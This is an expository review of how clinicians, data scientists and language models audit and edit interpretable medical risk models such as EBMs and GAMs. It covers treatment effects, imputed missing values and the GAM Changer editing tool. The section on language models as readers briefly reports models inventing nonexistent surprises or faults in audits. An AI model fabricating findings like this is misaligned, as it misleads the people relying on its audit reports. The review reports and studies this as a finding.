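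Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look less risky without making it look protective. In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained EBMs on 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the northwestern United States. In their model of stillbirth before labour, long-term high blood pressure ranked only 20th of 29 inputs. They suggest this is because doctors watch these women more closely and deliver their babies earlier. If a hospital relaxed this care because of the low ranking, the risk could rise again.

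The ranking alone is weak evidence for this, because such rankings understate the importance of uncommon conditions. But the same condition ranked third for pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks, with the same number of births and inputs, so its rarity cannot be the whole explanation. However, a strong link with pre-eclampsia is expected, because pre-eclampsia is itself a disorder of high blood pressure.

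A treatment can also look harmful because doctors give it to the patients most at risk. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* (Twick, Zahavi and colleagues, 2022) found that patients who received antibiotics in the two hours before surgery had five times the odds of a wound infection. Doctors give these antibiotics to prevent infection, and the pattern probably arises because they give them more often before operations with a high infection risk.

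Twick and colleagues used a black-box model to study 4,004 operations at an Israeli hospital. They tried to keep out strange rules by allowing only inputs that earlier medical studies had identified as risk factors. This barely reduced accuracy. For infections predicted after surgery, the AUC was 0.853 with 15 inputs, against 0.857 with 56 inputs chosen freely. But such a filter does not control whether the model treats an input as raising or lowering risk. Asthma would have passed it, since doctors already regarded asthma as a risk factor in pneumonia.

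### Missing tests and invented values

Missing data caused some of the oddest curves in the pneumonia model, and later audits found the same problem in other records. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examined an EBM that predicted death in the oldest version of MIMIC. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous, and the predicted risk mostly fell as the ratio rose, but the curve had a deep, narrow dip at 323.

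About 60% of the patients had no recorded ratio, and the dataset gave all of them the average of the others, 323.6. Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who are breathing well, so the model had learned that a value of 323 meant a healthy patient. That was correct for the patients with no recorded ratio, but those whose measured ratio was near 323 were at higher risk, and the model would have rated them as safe.

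Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a separate code and retraining. They note that nobody could repair this curve by hand, because healthy and sick patients fall at the same point. In the pneumonia model, the researchers could fill the gap in the heart-rate curve with a sensible score because no patients had values there.

They also wrote a program to find such dips automatically. It measures how sharply each curve bends at every point, marks roughly the most extreme 5% of points as outliers, and checks whether the input's average value falls on one of them. It flagged four of 13 continuous inputs, including one with a spike that a person could easily have overlooked. The reversal test of Lengerich and colleagues would miss these dips because it is designed to detect only peaks, but their jump test might catch the edges.

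More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. Two popular methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other findings or from similar patients. For the P/F ratio, both methods spread the healthy patients across values from near 0 to 800, which lowered the predicted risk for a much wider range of sick patients than the single dip had. The error would also be harder to notice because the curve had no obvious spike.

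To find out why values were missing, Chen and colleagues trained more EBMs to predict which tests a patient would lack. They could predict missing sodium almost perfectly (AUC about 0.98), mainly from whether bilirubin was also missing. Both are in the larger standard set of blood tests. Urea was more often missing in patients with a normal temperature, which suggests that doctors ordered fewer blood tests for people who seemed well. Like the treatment records for sodium and creatinine, these models provide a way to check an explanation against what doctors did.

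*Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) proves that a model can predict better from the fact that a value is missing than from the correct value. A developer who wants only accuracy therefore has good reason to keep a record of which values are missing. If doctors skip a test for patients who look well, for example, filling in the true result removes the evidence of the doctor's impression. As with blood urea in the pneumonia model, the gain lasts only while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way.

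In the maternal models, women with no recorded ethnicity had the lowest risk of both severe illness and shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Women with no recorded race, however, were among those at highest risk of shoulder dystocia. Bosschieter and colleagues say the reason for the low risk is unclear. They propose setting the race and ethnicity terms to zero before anyone uses such a model, which would remove these effects and any others in those terms.

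Outcome data can also be missing. In *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to predict heart damage after operations at the University Hospital Tübingen in Germany. Detecting this damage requires a troponin blood test, but only 9,824 of 296,928 surgical stays included one after the operation. The tested patients were older and had riskier operations, and 28.5% of them had heart damage.

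Sailer and colleagues argue that the model's good calibration suggests it learned about real risk and did not merely copy doctors' testing habits. But they could measure calibration only in patients whom doctors had tested, so it is weak evidence about the rest. They therefore limit the model's use to patients whom doctors are already considering testing.

### A clinical team reads 85 terms

Most of these findings came from researchers looking for interesting curves, but in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had a clinical team review an entire model and decide which terms to keep. They used data from 15,589 intensive-care stays at the University Hospital Münster between 2006 and 2019. After 891 of them (5.7%), the patient returned to intensive or intermediate care or died within three days of leaving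 intensive care.

The records yielded 1,423 possible inputs, too many to read. A program selected the 80 most useful curves and added five terms that each combine two inputs. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected all 85 in four hours, or about three minutes each. At that pace, inspecting the 4,456-term readmission model from 2015 would take more than 200 hours.

The team had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem. They found 17 terms that they could not interpret, 13 that contradicted medical knowledge, eight that reflected quirks in how the hospital had produced the data, and none that encoded unfair differences in care. Some terms had more than one problem, so 33 terms were problematic in total. The team removed 18 of them, including all five pair terms, and kept the other 15.

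Five of the removed curves concerned a test of blood clotting time. One assigned a lower risk to patients whose longest time was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The physicians traced this to the way the hospital used to measure clotting in heart-surgery patients. The hospital had changed that procedure in 2019, so the rule would not hold for future patients. The physicians noticed the change because the team read each curve alongside a plot of how many patients had each value.

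Another curve gave a raised risk to patients whose haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) was between about 25% and 28.5%, but a lower risk to patients just below that range. Doctors would expect risk to keep rising as haematocrit falls. The paper presents this curve as one the team removed, but its full list of terms does not mark it as removed.

The team kept the most important single curve, which may be worth re-examining. It assigned a lower risk to patients whose breathing tube had come out 0.4 to 4.1 days before they left than to patients with no recorded tube. The team does not explain this in the paper, but perhaps many patients in the first group had needed a tube only for a planned operation and were recovering normally.

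The accuracy of the model at each stage was:

| Model | Terms | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,423 | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Selected curves | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Selected curves and pair terms | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the audit | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The last column measures how well a model identifies the patients who return without raising too many false alarms, and guessing would score about 0.06. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the audit, and Hegselmann and colleagues report that the audit improved performance on new data. But the gain probably came from removing the pair terms, because the model had already reached 0.681 before the program added them. Removing 13 single curves as well barely changed the AUC. The safer conclusion is that the team could delete a fifth of the model without a measurable loss.

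The final model was about as accurate as a black-box model built from boosted trees, which had an AUC of 0.665, but neither was very accurate. If a hospital wanted to catch half of the patients who would return, only about 11% of the warnings would be correct.

The physicians found it hard to decide which terms to remove because most curves had some questionable feature. They removed a term only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. That standard could leave in a rule that is dangerous for a small group. They also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without good evidence, and to trust the model more when they understood a curve less. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different terms. They add that the automatic selection may have discarded inputs that would have helped the team recognize a misleading rule.

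### Too few patients, or a discovery?

A surprising curve may also result from sparse data. In the Tübingen model, the risk of heart damage was high for patients with low haemoglobin, as doctors would expect, but it also rose slightly at very high levels. Sailer and colleagues suggest that sparse data may explain this second rise, and they report no change to the curve. The rise could still be real. In the covid-19 model of Lengerich and colleagues, a higher haematocrit, which usually goes with higher haemoglobin, raised the risk of death after accounting for other findings. Because that model covered a different disease and outcome, its result is only a reason to re-examine the Tübingen curve.

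One way to check whether a pattern arose by chance is to retrain the model on different numbers of patients. Bosschieter and colleagues did this with random samples ranging from 500 births to the full dataset. The curve linking body mass index to early pre-eclampsia moved rapidly towards its final shape once the samples grew beyond 2,000 births, of which only 39 involved the condition. The final curve has several sharp jumps, which the researchers think reflect medical interventions. A pattern that persists as the sample grows is probably not noise, but this check cannot separate a treatment effect from a biological one, because both are present in every sample.

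In the same study, the mother's height was the second most important of 56 inputs for predicting shoulder dystocia, after the baby's weight, and shorter women had a higher risk. This finding is the best candidate for a real discovery. Doctors do not usually treat height as a major risk factor. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest that taller women may have wider pelvic openings, but note that height is also related to social background.

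The researchers excluded caesarean births, which makes the finding somewhat more convincing. Doctors may well recommend a caesarean to a short woman who is expecting a large baby, so the exclusion may have removed some of the riskiest short women from the data and made height look less important than it is. Height is a useful predictor, but the explanation for it is unproven. The researchers recommend studying pelvic measurements, which could test it. The model also used the baby's actual weight, which doctors can only estimate before birth, so it would probably be less accurate in practice.

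### Audits before use and audits after the fact

All six studies that examined EBMs were retrospective analyses of old records, so no patient's care depended on the results. None reports that a hospital later used the audited model. The Tübingen project is the closest. Its team has designed a system that would draw on hospital records and show staff each patient's risk. Parts of the system already run locally, but its use in routine care is still only planned.

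This seems to be common beyond EBMs. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported a method of explaining their predictions. Most ranked the inputs by importance after training. Few connected the explanations to treatment decisions, what clinicians did, or use on new patients.

The audits are also not all independent of one another, because Caruana co-wrote four of the six, including both papers led by Lengerich. The other two came from German teams without this connection, and neither attributes a misleading curve to successful treatment. They mainly reported curves that were hard to interpret, changes in measurement and sparse data. The evidence that treatment often reverses a risk therefore comes largely from one group of collaborators, although other researchers can check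 the sodium and creatinine patterns in a public database.

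## How reliably do readers spot a dangerous rule?

An audit can fail because a curve misrepresents the data or because the reader overlooks what the curve shows. Equally accurate GAMs trained on the same records can have very different curves, so whether a dangerous rule is visible depends partly on the training method. When researchers put an error into a dataset and asked 11 data scientists about the plot that showed it, seven noticed nothing wrong.

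### Equally accurate models with different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained GAMs by nine methods on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. On those records the EBM had an AUC of 0.853, a spline GAM 0.852 and logistic regression 0.837. The gap between the EBM and the spline GAM is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so a hospital has no reason to prefer either for its accuracy. Their similar accuracy also weakens a 2015 argument by Caruana and colleagues, who took the fine detail in their curves to be real because their spline GAM, which lacked it, was less accurate.

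Models trained on the same data could show completely different curves for the same input. In a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, used to predict whether they reoffended, a spline GAM showed a strong effect of race, while a "greedy" variant of the EBM showed none and was slightly more accurate. The ordinary EBM updates the curve for each input in turn, but the greedy variant always updates the curve that reduces the error most. It therefore relies on a few strong inputs, and the effect of a weaker input can end up in the curves of correlated inputs. A reader who saw a flat line for race might conclude that race made no difference to the predictions.

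Some small groups also got worse predictions from the greedy variant. On census data, where the models predicted people's incomes, its error was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. Among the defendants, its error was 6% higher for 31 Asian people and 2% lower for 11 Native Americans, but groups this small can easily differ by chance. The equivalent in a hospital model would be a rare diagnosis with a flat curve, which an auditor would pass even though the model misjudged the patients who had it. The greedy steps that InterpretML added to the EBM in 2024 work on a similar principle, but Chang and colleagues tested the older software.

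They also checked which methods recover a known curve by training a GAM on real patients, using it to generate artificial outcomes, and fitting each method to those outcomes. When the true curve for systolic blood pressure was smooth, the EBM still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The same paper attributes drops near 175, 200 and 225 in the real intensive-care data to doctors' treatment thresholds, but at least some of them could be products of the method. A jump in an EBM is therefore weak evidence of a treatment effect unless treatment records support it.

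Splines have the opposite weakness. Filled-in values cause a narrow dip in the curve for the P/F ratio, and the spline could not drop sharply enough to follow it. Instead, it bent the curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk for patients in that range. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs on balance, partly because these models make such errors in the data visible.

### Two inputs that nearly always agree

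Correlated inputs make these disagreements possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 pneumonia patients include 100 who have asthma and use an inhaler, five who have asthma but no inhaler, and five who use an inhaler for some other reason. The risk of death is 10% for patients with neither and 6.9% for patients with both, a difference of 0.4 in log odds. All four of these models fit those two large groups exactly:

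| Model | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Risk with both | Risk with asthma only | Risk with inhaler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 10% |
| B | 0 | −0.4 | 6.9% | 10% | 6.9% |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | 6.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| D | −1.4 | +1.0 | 6.9% | 2.7% | 23% |

The four models' predictions differ for only ten patients, and each model predicts about one death among them, so test results could not distinguish the models. A doctor who read model A would find the asthma rule. In model B, asthma appears to make no difference, and the doctor might accept the inhaler term as a sensible sign that treatment works. Model D makes asthma look extremely protective and inhalers dangerous. Training by small steps in rotation tends to produce model C, while greedy training tends to produce A or B.

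The two terms add up to −0.4 in every model, so an auditor who read correlated inputs together and checked how having both findings changes the prediction for a typical patient would get the same answer each time.

### Searching the set of near-equal models

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to examine many such models at once. They treat each curve as a series of flat steps, so a list of step heights, ω, describes the whole model. The "Rashomon set" contains every model whose error L, which includes a penalty for complexity, stays below a chosen limit, such as 1% above the lowest possible. Near the best model, ω*, the error is approximately

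L(ω) ≈ L(ω*) + ½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the error grows as the step heights change. The models within the limit form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions where the error grows most slowly. In the inhaler example, raising the asthma term and lowering the inhaler term by the same amount changes the predictions for only ten patients, while raising both changes them for 110. With the baseline held fixed, the ellipsoid around model C is about six times as long in the first direction as in the second. The researchers start from this approximation, adjust it to fit the true set more closely, then draw as many models from it as they like.

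Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models and checked them for a dip near 330 in the P/F curve. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, and some of the others had an upward jump at the same place. The step they examined contained only about 0.012% of the patients, or roughly three people, so its height hardly affected the error. That small share is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that about 60% of patients had the filled-in value that causes the dip. Zhong and colleagues may have sampled a nearly empty step next to the one containing that value, in which case their result is weak evidence about the filled-in values.

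An auditor can still use the method to check whether nearly every good model contains a certain rule. If so, changing the training method won't remove it. The pneumonia rules for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain appeared in every type of model that Lengerich and colleagues tried in 2025, which is a rougher version of this check. But a rule can pass the check and still be dangerous, because a dangerous rule can describe the records accurately.

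### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had GAM plots, and the other five had plots from SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a black-box model's predictions. The researchers had altered the data to include common mistakes. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which produced a spike at that age. The dip in the P/F curve came from the same kind of error.

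| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| One job category recorded under several names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also directed them to the relevant plot, for instance by asking how age was related to income. An auditor who reads dozens of curves without such hints would probably miss more. The participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the spike in a GAM plot said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

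A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and models. People who saw GAM plots answered factual questions more accurately than those who saw SHAP plots, and found the task less demanding. But only 1.9% of all participants could accurately explain the score axis on the plots for single inputs, and 48% did not understand it at all. Many mistook the score for the model's prediction.

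The researchers gave about half of these people false explanations, swapping the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready, though more experienced people were more cautious.

Several of the EBM's developers, including Nori and Caruana, co-wrote this study, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain its unfavourable results. But the participants were not doctors, and nobody's health depended on their answers. No one appears to have planted a dangerous rule in a medical GAM and counted how many doctors found it. The physicians in Münster judged 33 of 85 terms problematic, but nobody knew how many bad terms there were, so we can't tell how many they missed.

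### Do clear models help people catch errors in use?

Doctors who can see a model's rules might be more likely to notice when it misjudges a patient. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some could see how much the model added for each feature.

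The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this error less than people who could not. In the third, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model, and the two groups corrected the error about equally. In the fourth, people who could see the workings again corrected the error less, but the difference disappeared when a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

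Participants judged one apartment at a time, whereas an auditor looks for bad rules before anyone uses the model. The researchers did something close to an audit when they saw the large weight the model gave to bathrooms, realized it would cause errors, and designed the unusual apartments around it. So the study gives some support to reading a model in advance, but little to relying on doctors to catch its mistakes while treating patients. It also suggests asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the prediction, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test doctors or medical decisions.

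### Why asthma was easy to notice

The asthma rule was unusually easy to catch because doctors already regarded asthma as dangerous in pneumonia, and a yes-or-no input has only one rule to read. By 2015, Caruana also knew what to look for. Finding it again is therefore weak evidence that readers can find unfamiliar rules. The chest-pain rule is better evidence, because the 1990s project had not reported it and the 2015 team found it by reading the plots.

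Readers tend to be alarmed when a term has the wrong sign, but treatment can also shrink a term without reversing its sign. This may have happened with long-term high blood pressure in the stillbirth model. A doctor who expected the condition to raise the risk would see nothing wrong, but the model would understate the danger of reducing treatment.

Readers have no such expectation for many inputs. Few doctors could say in advance how the risk of death should change as one type of white blood cell rises from 40% to 60% of the total. Pair terms are even harder to judge, because the reader needs to know what two findings should do together beyond their separate effects. A reader can also be wrong to object to a surprising curve. If the link between a mother's height and shoulder dystocia is real, an auditor who deleted every unexpected term would have deleted it along with the errors.

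### Language models as readers

A language model is trained on far more medical text than any one doctor has read, and it does not tire after a hundred plots. An EBM curve can also be written exactly as text, as a list of input ranges with a score for each. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a GAM trained on the pneumonia records. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they supplied one curve at a time, asked for a summary of each, and then asked for a ranking of the surprises.

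*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 could read such curves. GPT-4 gave the correct score for 64 of 75 points and recognized 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell. It found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, while the older GPT-3.5 found it in only nine. These figures are for models from 2023, and current models are much more capable.

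For the pneumonia model, GPT-4 named heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium as the most surprising inputs. Some of its warnings were useful. It noticed that the albumin data included impossible negative values, and suggested that patients with very high creatinine might survive more often because they received more aggressive care. But it did not list asthma, chronic lung disease or chest pain.

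At least one of GPT-4's warnings was mistaken. It flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, because it associated high blood pressure with poor health. But in pneumonia, low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign and one of the five items in the CURB-65 severity score.

GPT-4 also misread the scale when asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It converted the age curve's contribution of 0.29 directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues call this answer correct, but it leaves out the baseline. With a baseline of −2.2, the score would be −1.91 and the risk about 13%. Many people in the survey by Kaur and colleagues made the same mistake, treating the score as the prediction.

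### Reading the curve or remembering the paper

The asthma rule is a poor test of a language model because so many papers describe it. The pneumonia records have never been public, but a language model could learn from these papers that asthma looked protective and repeat this without reading the curve. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized parts of many popular public datasets, though not of new ones. A language model can also report surprises without having a curve to read. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about a pneumonia GAM without supplying one, it invented five surprises, with explanations. GPT-4 replied that it could not see a model.

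Altering the curves can show whether a language model is reading them. Bordt and colleagues took a GAM of survival on the Titanic and swapped the scores for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and it called this counterintuitive. It also followed the curves when the researchers inverted a model of iris flowers, although it had seen the original data in training. These are only two examples, and neither is medical. A more relevant test, which neither paper reports, would make asthma raise the risk in the pneumonia model and check whether the language model still called it protective.

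### Planted flaws in stroke models

Researchers can also avoid the problem by planting flaws that no publication describes. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained two EBMs and six other models, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt step in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told which ones were flawed. It could not see the curves, so it had to work out the rules by submitting invented patients and examining the predictions.

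GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, including every audit of a flawed EBM, and nearly always listed that flaw first. A typical audit took 16 minutes. However, the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find them caught all 24 flaws. The study therefore doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

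Most of the planted flaws were also large. The only flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed, in all three audits, was the smallest reversal, which changed an effect from about +0.29 to −0.29 in log odds. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data is smaller still, at about −0.22. It might be easier to find in an EBM, where an auditor can read the term directly, but the study did not test this.

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems for each EBM and 1.5 for each logistic regression. Of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these failures were real but small steps, but the researchers could not find 15% of all the checked problems in the model. Even for models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 audits listed at least one problem. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision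 networks* (2026) reports a similar weakness with neural networks. A language model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but when the researchers forced it to give a verdict in a repeated audit, it described a fault that did not exist.

Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising patterns in a model tend to be discoveries. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. When the researchers kept only the relationships that passed a statistical check on the training data, 33% held, about the same share as for candidates from an ordinary regression that had passed the same check.

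## Can a flawed rule be edited while the rest of the model is kept?

A person who finds a dangerous rule in a GAM can change it by hand and leave the other terms alone, because the model only adds its terms together. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues suggested two repairs for the asthma rule: remove the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change takes seconds, but choosing the right value is much harder, because the records that produced a dangerous rule rarely show what should replace it. They also can't show whether the edited model is safer.

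### The operations of GAM Changer

Editing a GAM used to mean writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, described GAM Changer, a free program that lets doctors and data scientists edit the plots of an EBM with a mouse. The program runs in a web browser on the user's own computer. The user loads a trained model and a sample of patients with known outcomes, selects part of a plot and chooses an operation:

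- **Delete** sets the selected scores to zero, which is the average contribution of that input.
- **Align** gives the whole selection the score at its left end, the score at its right end, or the average.
- **Interpolate** draws a straight line from one end of the selection to the other.
- **Make monotone** changes the scores as little as possible so that they only rise or only fall.

The user can also drag scores up or down freely. To make a curve rise, the program finds new scores g_k that minimize

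Σ n_k (g_k − f_k)², with g_1 ≤ g_2 ≤ g_3 and so on

Here f_k is the old score of step k in the curve and n_k is the number of patients in that step. Suppose three neighbouring temperature ranges have scores of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.6, and contain 100, 100 and 50 children. The last two scores are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their weighted average, (100 × 1.2 + 50 × 0.6) / 150 = 1.0. This removes the dip but also lowers the score of the 100 children in the middle range. Aligning the last two ranges to the left would instead raise the last score to 1.2, which would remove the dip without lowering any child's score.

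After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy, its AUC and the number of errors of each kind. It can do this for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists the inputs on which the selected patients differ most from the others, so a user can see whom an edit will affect.

The program saves every edit with a timestamp, an identifier and a note, which the user can rewrite to explain the edit. Users can undo an edit or return to an earlier version, and they must confirm all their edits before saving the final model.

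### Edits to asthma and age in the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues made three edits to an EBM that was trained on the 14,199 pneumonia patients and had an AUC of 0.853. A machine-learning researcher operated the program during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They measured the effects on 5,000 patients drawn at random from the training data. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) had already described the same edits as a hypothetical scenario.

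The first edit removed asthma's effect by raising its score from −0.2 to 0. The team called this conservative because asthma should arguably raise the risk, and said further experiments were needed to determine whether to adjust the term more.

The second edit removed the drop in risk above age 100, which had given these patients roughly the score of people 30 years younger. The physicians did not want to deprive very old people of care without good evidence that they were at lower risk, so the team levelled the curve at the score of slightly younger patients. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients, a disproportionate number of them women. The edited model misclassified two more survivors as deaths, which lowered its accuracy by 2/5,000, or 0.0004.

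That figure shows that the edit did little damage to the model's overall accuracy, but not that it was harmless or beneficial. Accuracy changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the cutoff between "will survive" and "will die", which the paper does not state. If the cutoff was the usual 50%, raising an asthmatic's risk from 8.9% to 10.9% would not affect accuracy, but a hospital that admitted everyone with a risk above 10% would admit that patient only after the edit.

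The third edit smoothed the jump in risk around age 86 by drawing a straight line from 81 to 87. This raises the scores of patients just below the jump, who might otherwise miss care. The edit is reasonable under either explanation that Caruana and colleagues suggested. If the jump is an accident of the data, the line removes it. If doctors treat people over 85 less intensively, better treatment accounts for part of the lower risk in slightly younger patients, so a higher score is closer to their untreated risk.

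The jump in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87 may be smaller than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues report a rise of 4.89%. If they mean percentage points, an average patient's age score would have to rise by more than 0.35, although the whole age curve runs only from about −0.4 to 0.5. They may have converted the age score into a probability without adding the baseline, as GPT-4 did with the same kind of curve. A jump of 0.2 in the score would then appear as almost 5 percentage points, when the real increase for an otherwise average patient would be about 2.5.

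The paper describes no edits to the terms for chronic lung disease or chest pain.

### A physician edits a sepsis model for children

The second model concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team had trained it on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its inputs were age, six measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the recorded reason for the visit, such as "pain" or "fever". Breathing rate and blood pressure were recorded as differences from the normal value for the child's age. The model had an AUC of 0.865 on test data. The physician edited three of its curves while discussing them with three other researchers.

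| Input | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Peak near 96 °F (35.6 °C) | Straight line from 95 to 96.5 °F | No physiological reason for more risk at 96 °F than at 95 °F |
| Temperature | Dip from 103 to 104 °F (39.4 to 40 °C) | Levelled | Doctors may be waiting to see whether fever medicine works |
| Temperature | Small dips from 104 to 105.5 °F (40 to 40.8 °C) | Made to rise only | A sick child could fall into a dip and go untreated |
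| Breathing rate | Risk falls at more than 21 breaths a minute below normal | Levelled | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 above normal | Made to rise only | Faster breathing should not lower the risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls at more than 15 mmHg below normal | Levelled at a score of 0.38 | Low pressure is a danger sign, and a false alarm is safer than a missed case |
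| Systolic blood pressure | Risk fluctuates from 60 to 80 above normal | Straight line | No physiological explanation |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk jumps at more than 95 above normal | None | Probably faulty readings, but a false alarm is safer |

The choice of operation sometimes depended on medical detail. For fast breathing, the physician chose the monotone operation over a simpler straight line to keep a flat stretch between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, often breathe at these rates and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

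The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, which is why one unexplained rise stayed in the model while unexplained falls did not. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for a disease such as prostate cancer, where they consider false positives in screening the greater danger. An edited curve therefore reflects a judgement about which error is worse, and another hospital might judge differently.

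Not every edit followed that preference. Removing the peak at 96 °F lowered the predicted risk for some children. The monotone operation may also have lowered it at high temperatures, because it averages each dip with the peak before it. The physician defended that edit with the comment "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." That is a good reason to raise the dips but not to lower the peaks beside them. The paper does not report how many children's scores fell.

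Another difficulty is that the model was trained to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had sepsis or died. Children could therefore look safe in the records because doctors treated them late or missed their illness, whereas the pneumonia patients could look safe because doctors treated them well. The physician's explanation for the dip between 103 and 104 °F fits this pattern, since a doctor who waits to see whether a fever comes down may start treatment after the period the model covers. The edit is sensible if that explanation is right, but comparing the model with doctors' past decisions can't confirm the explanation.

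### No published follow-up of the edited sepsis model

Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model for use and that they planned to monitor its performance there. There appears to be no published report that either happened. The edits show that a physician can change a model to match clinical knowledge, but there is no evidence yet that children received better care as a result.

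Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning*, also predicted what doctors would do for children with suspected sepsis, this time in a UK hospital. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* instead predicted sepsis itself within the next 48 hours, using records from five health systems. The models were trained on more than 1.6 million emergency visits and reached AUCs of 0.92 and 0.94, according to HealthDay's *AI May Help Predict Which Kids Seen in ED Will Develop Sepsis* (2025). These figures are not comparable with the edited model's 0.865, because that model predicted a different outcome.

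A trial of another tool shows how an edited model could be tested in use. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* reports a randomized trial in four children's emergency departments over five ten-week periods. The departments began using a prediction tool at different times, and the researchers measured how often children received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspected sepsis. In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI*, an interview about what appears to be the same trial, the researchers said that outcomes did not change in the patient population as a whole. An edited model would need its own trial because good predictions did not lead to a measurable benefit in this one.

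### The asthma edit in numbers

In the pneumonia data, 10.9% of patients died, which corresponds to a risk score of −2.10. Before the edit, the asthma rule lowered a patient's predicted odds of death by about 20%, or 0.22 points on the risk score.

| Asthma term | Risk score | Odds of death | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule kept (−0.22) | −2.32 | 0.10 | 8.9% |
| Rule deleted (0) | −2.10 | 0.12 | 10.9% |
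| Rule reversed (+0.22) | −1.88 | 0.15 | 13.2% |

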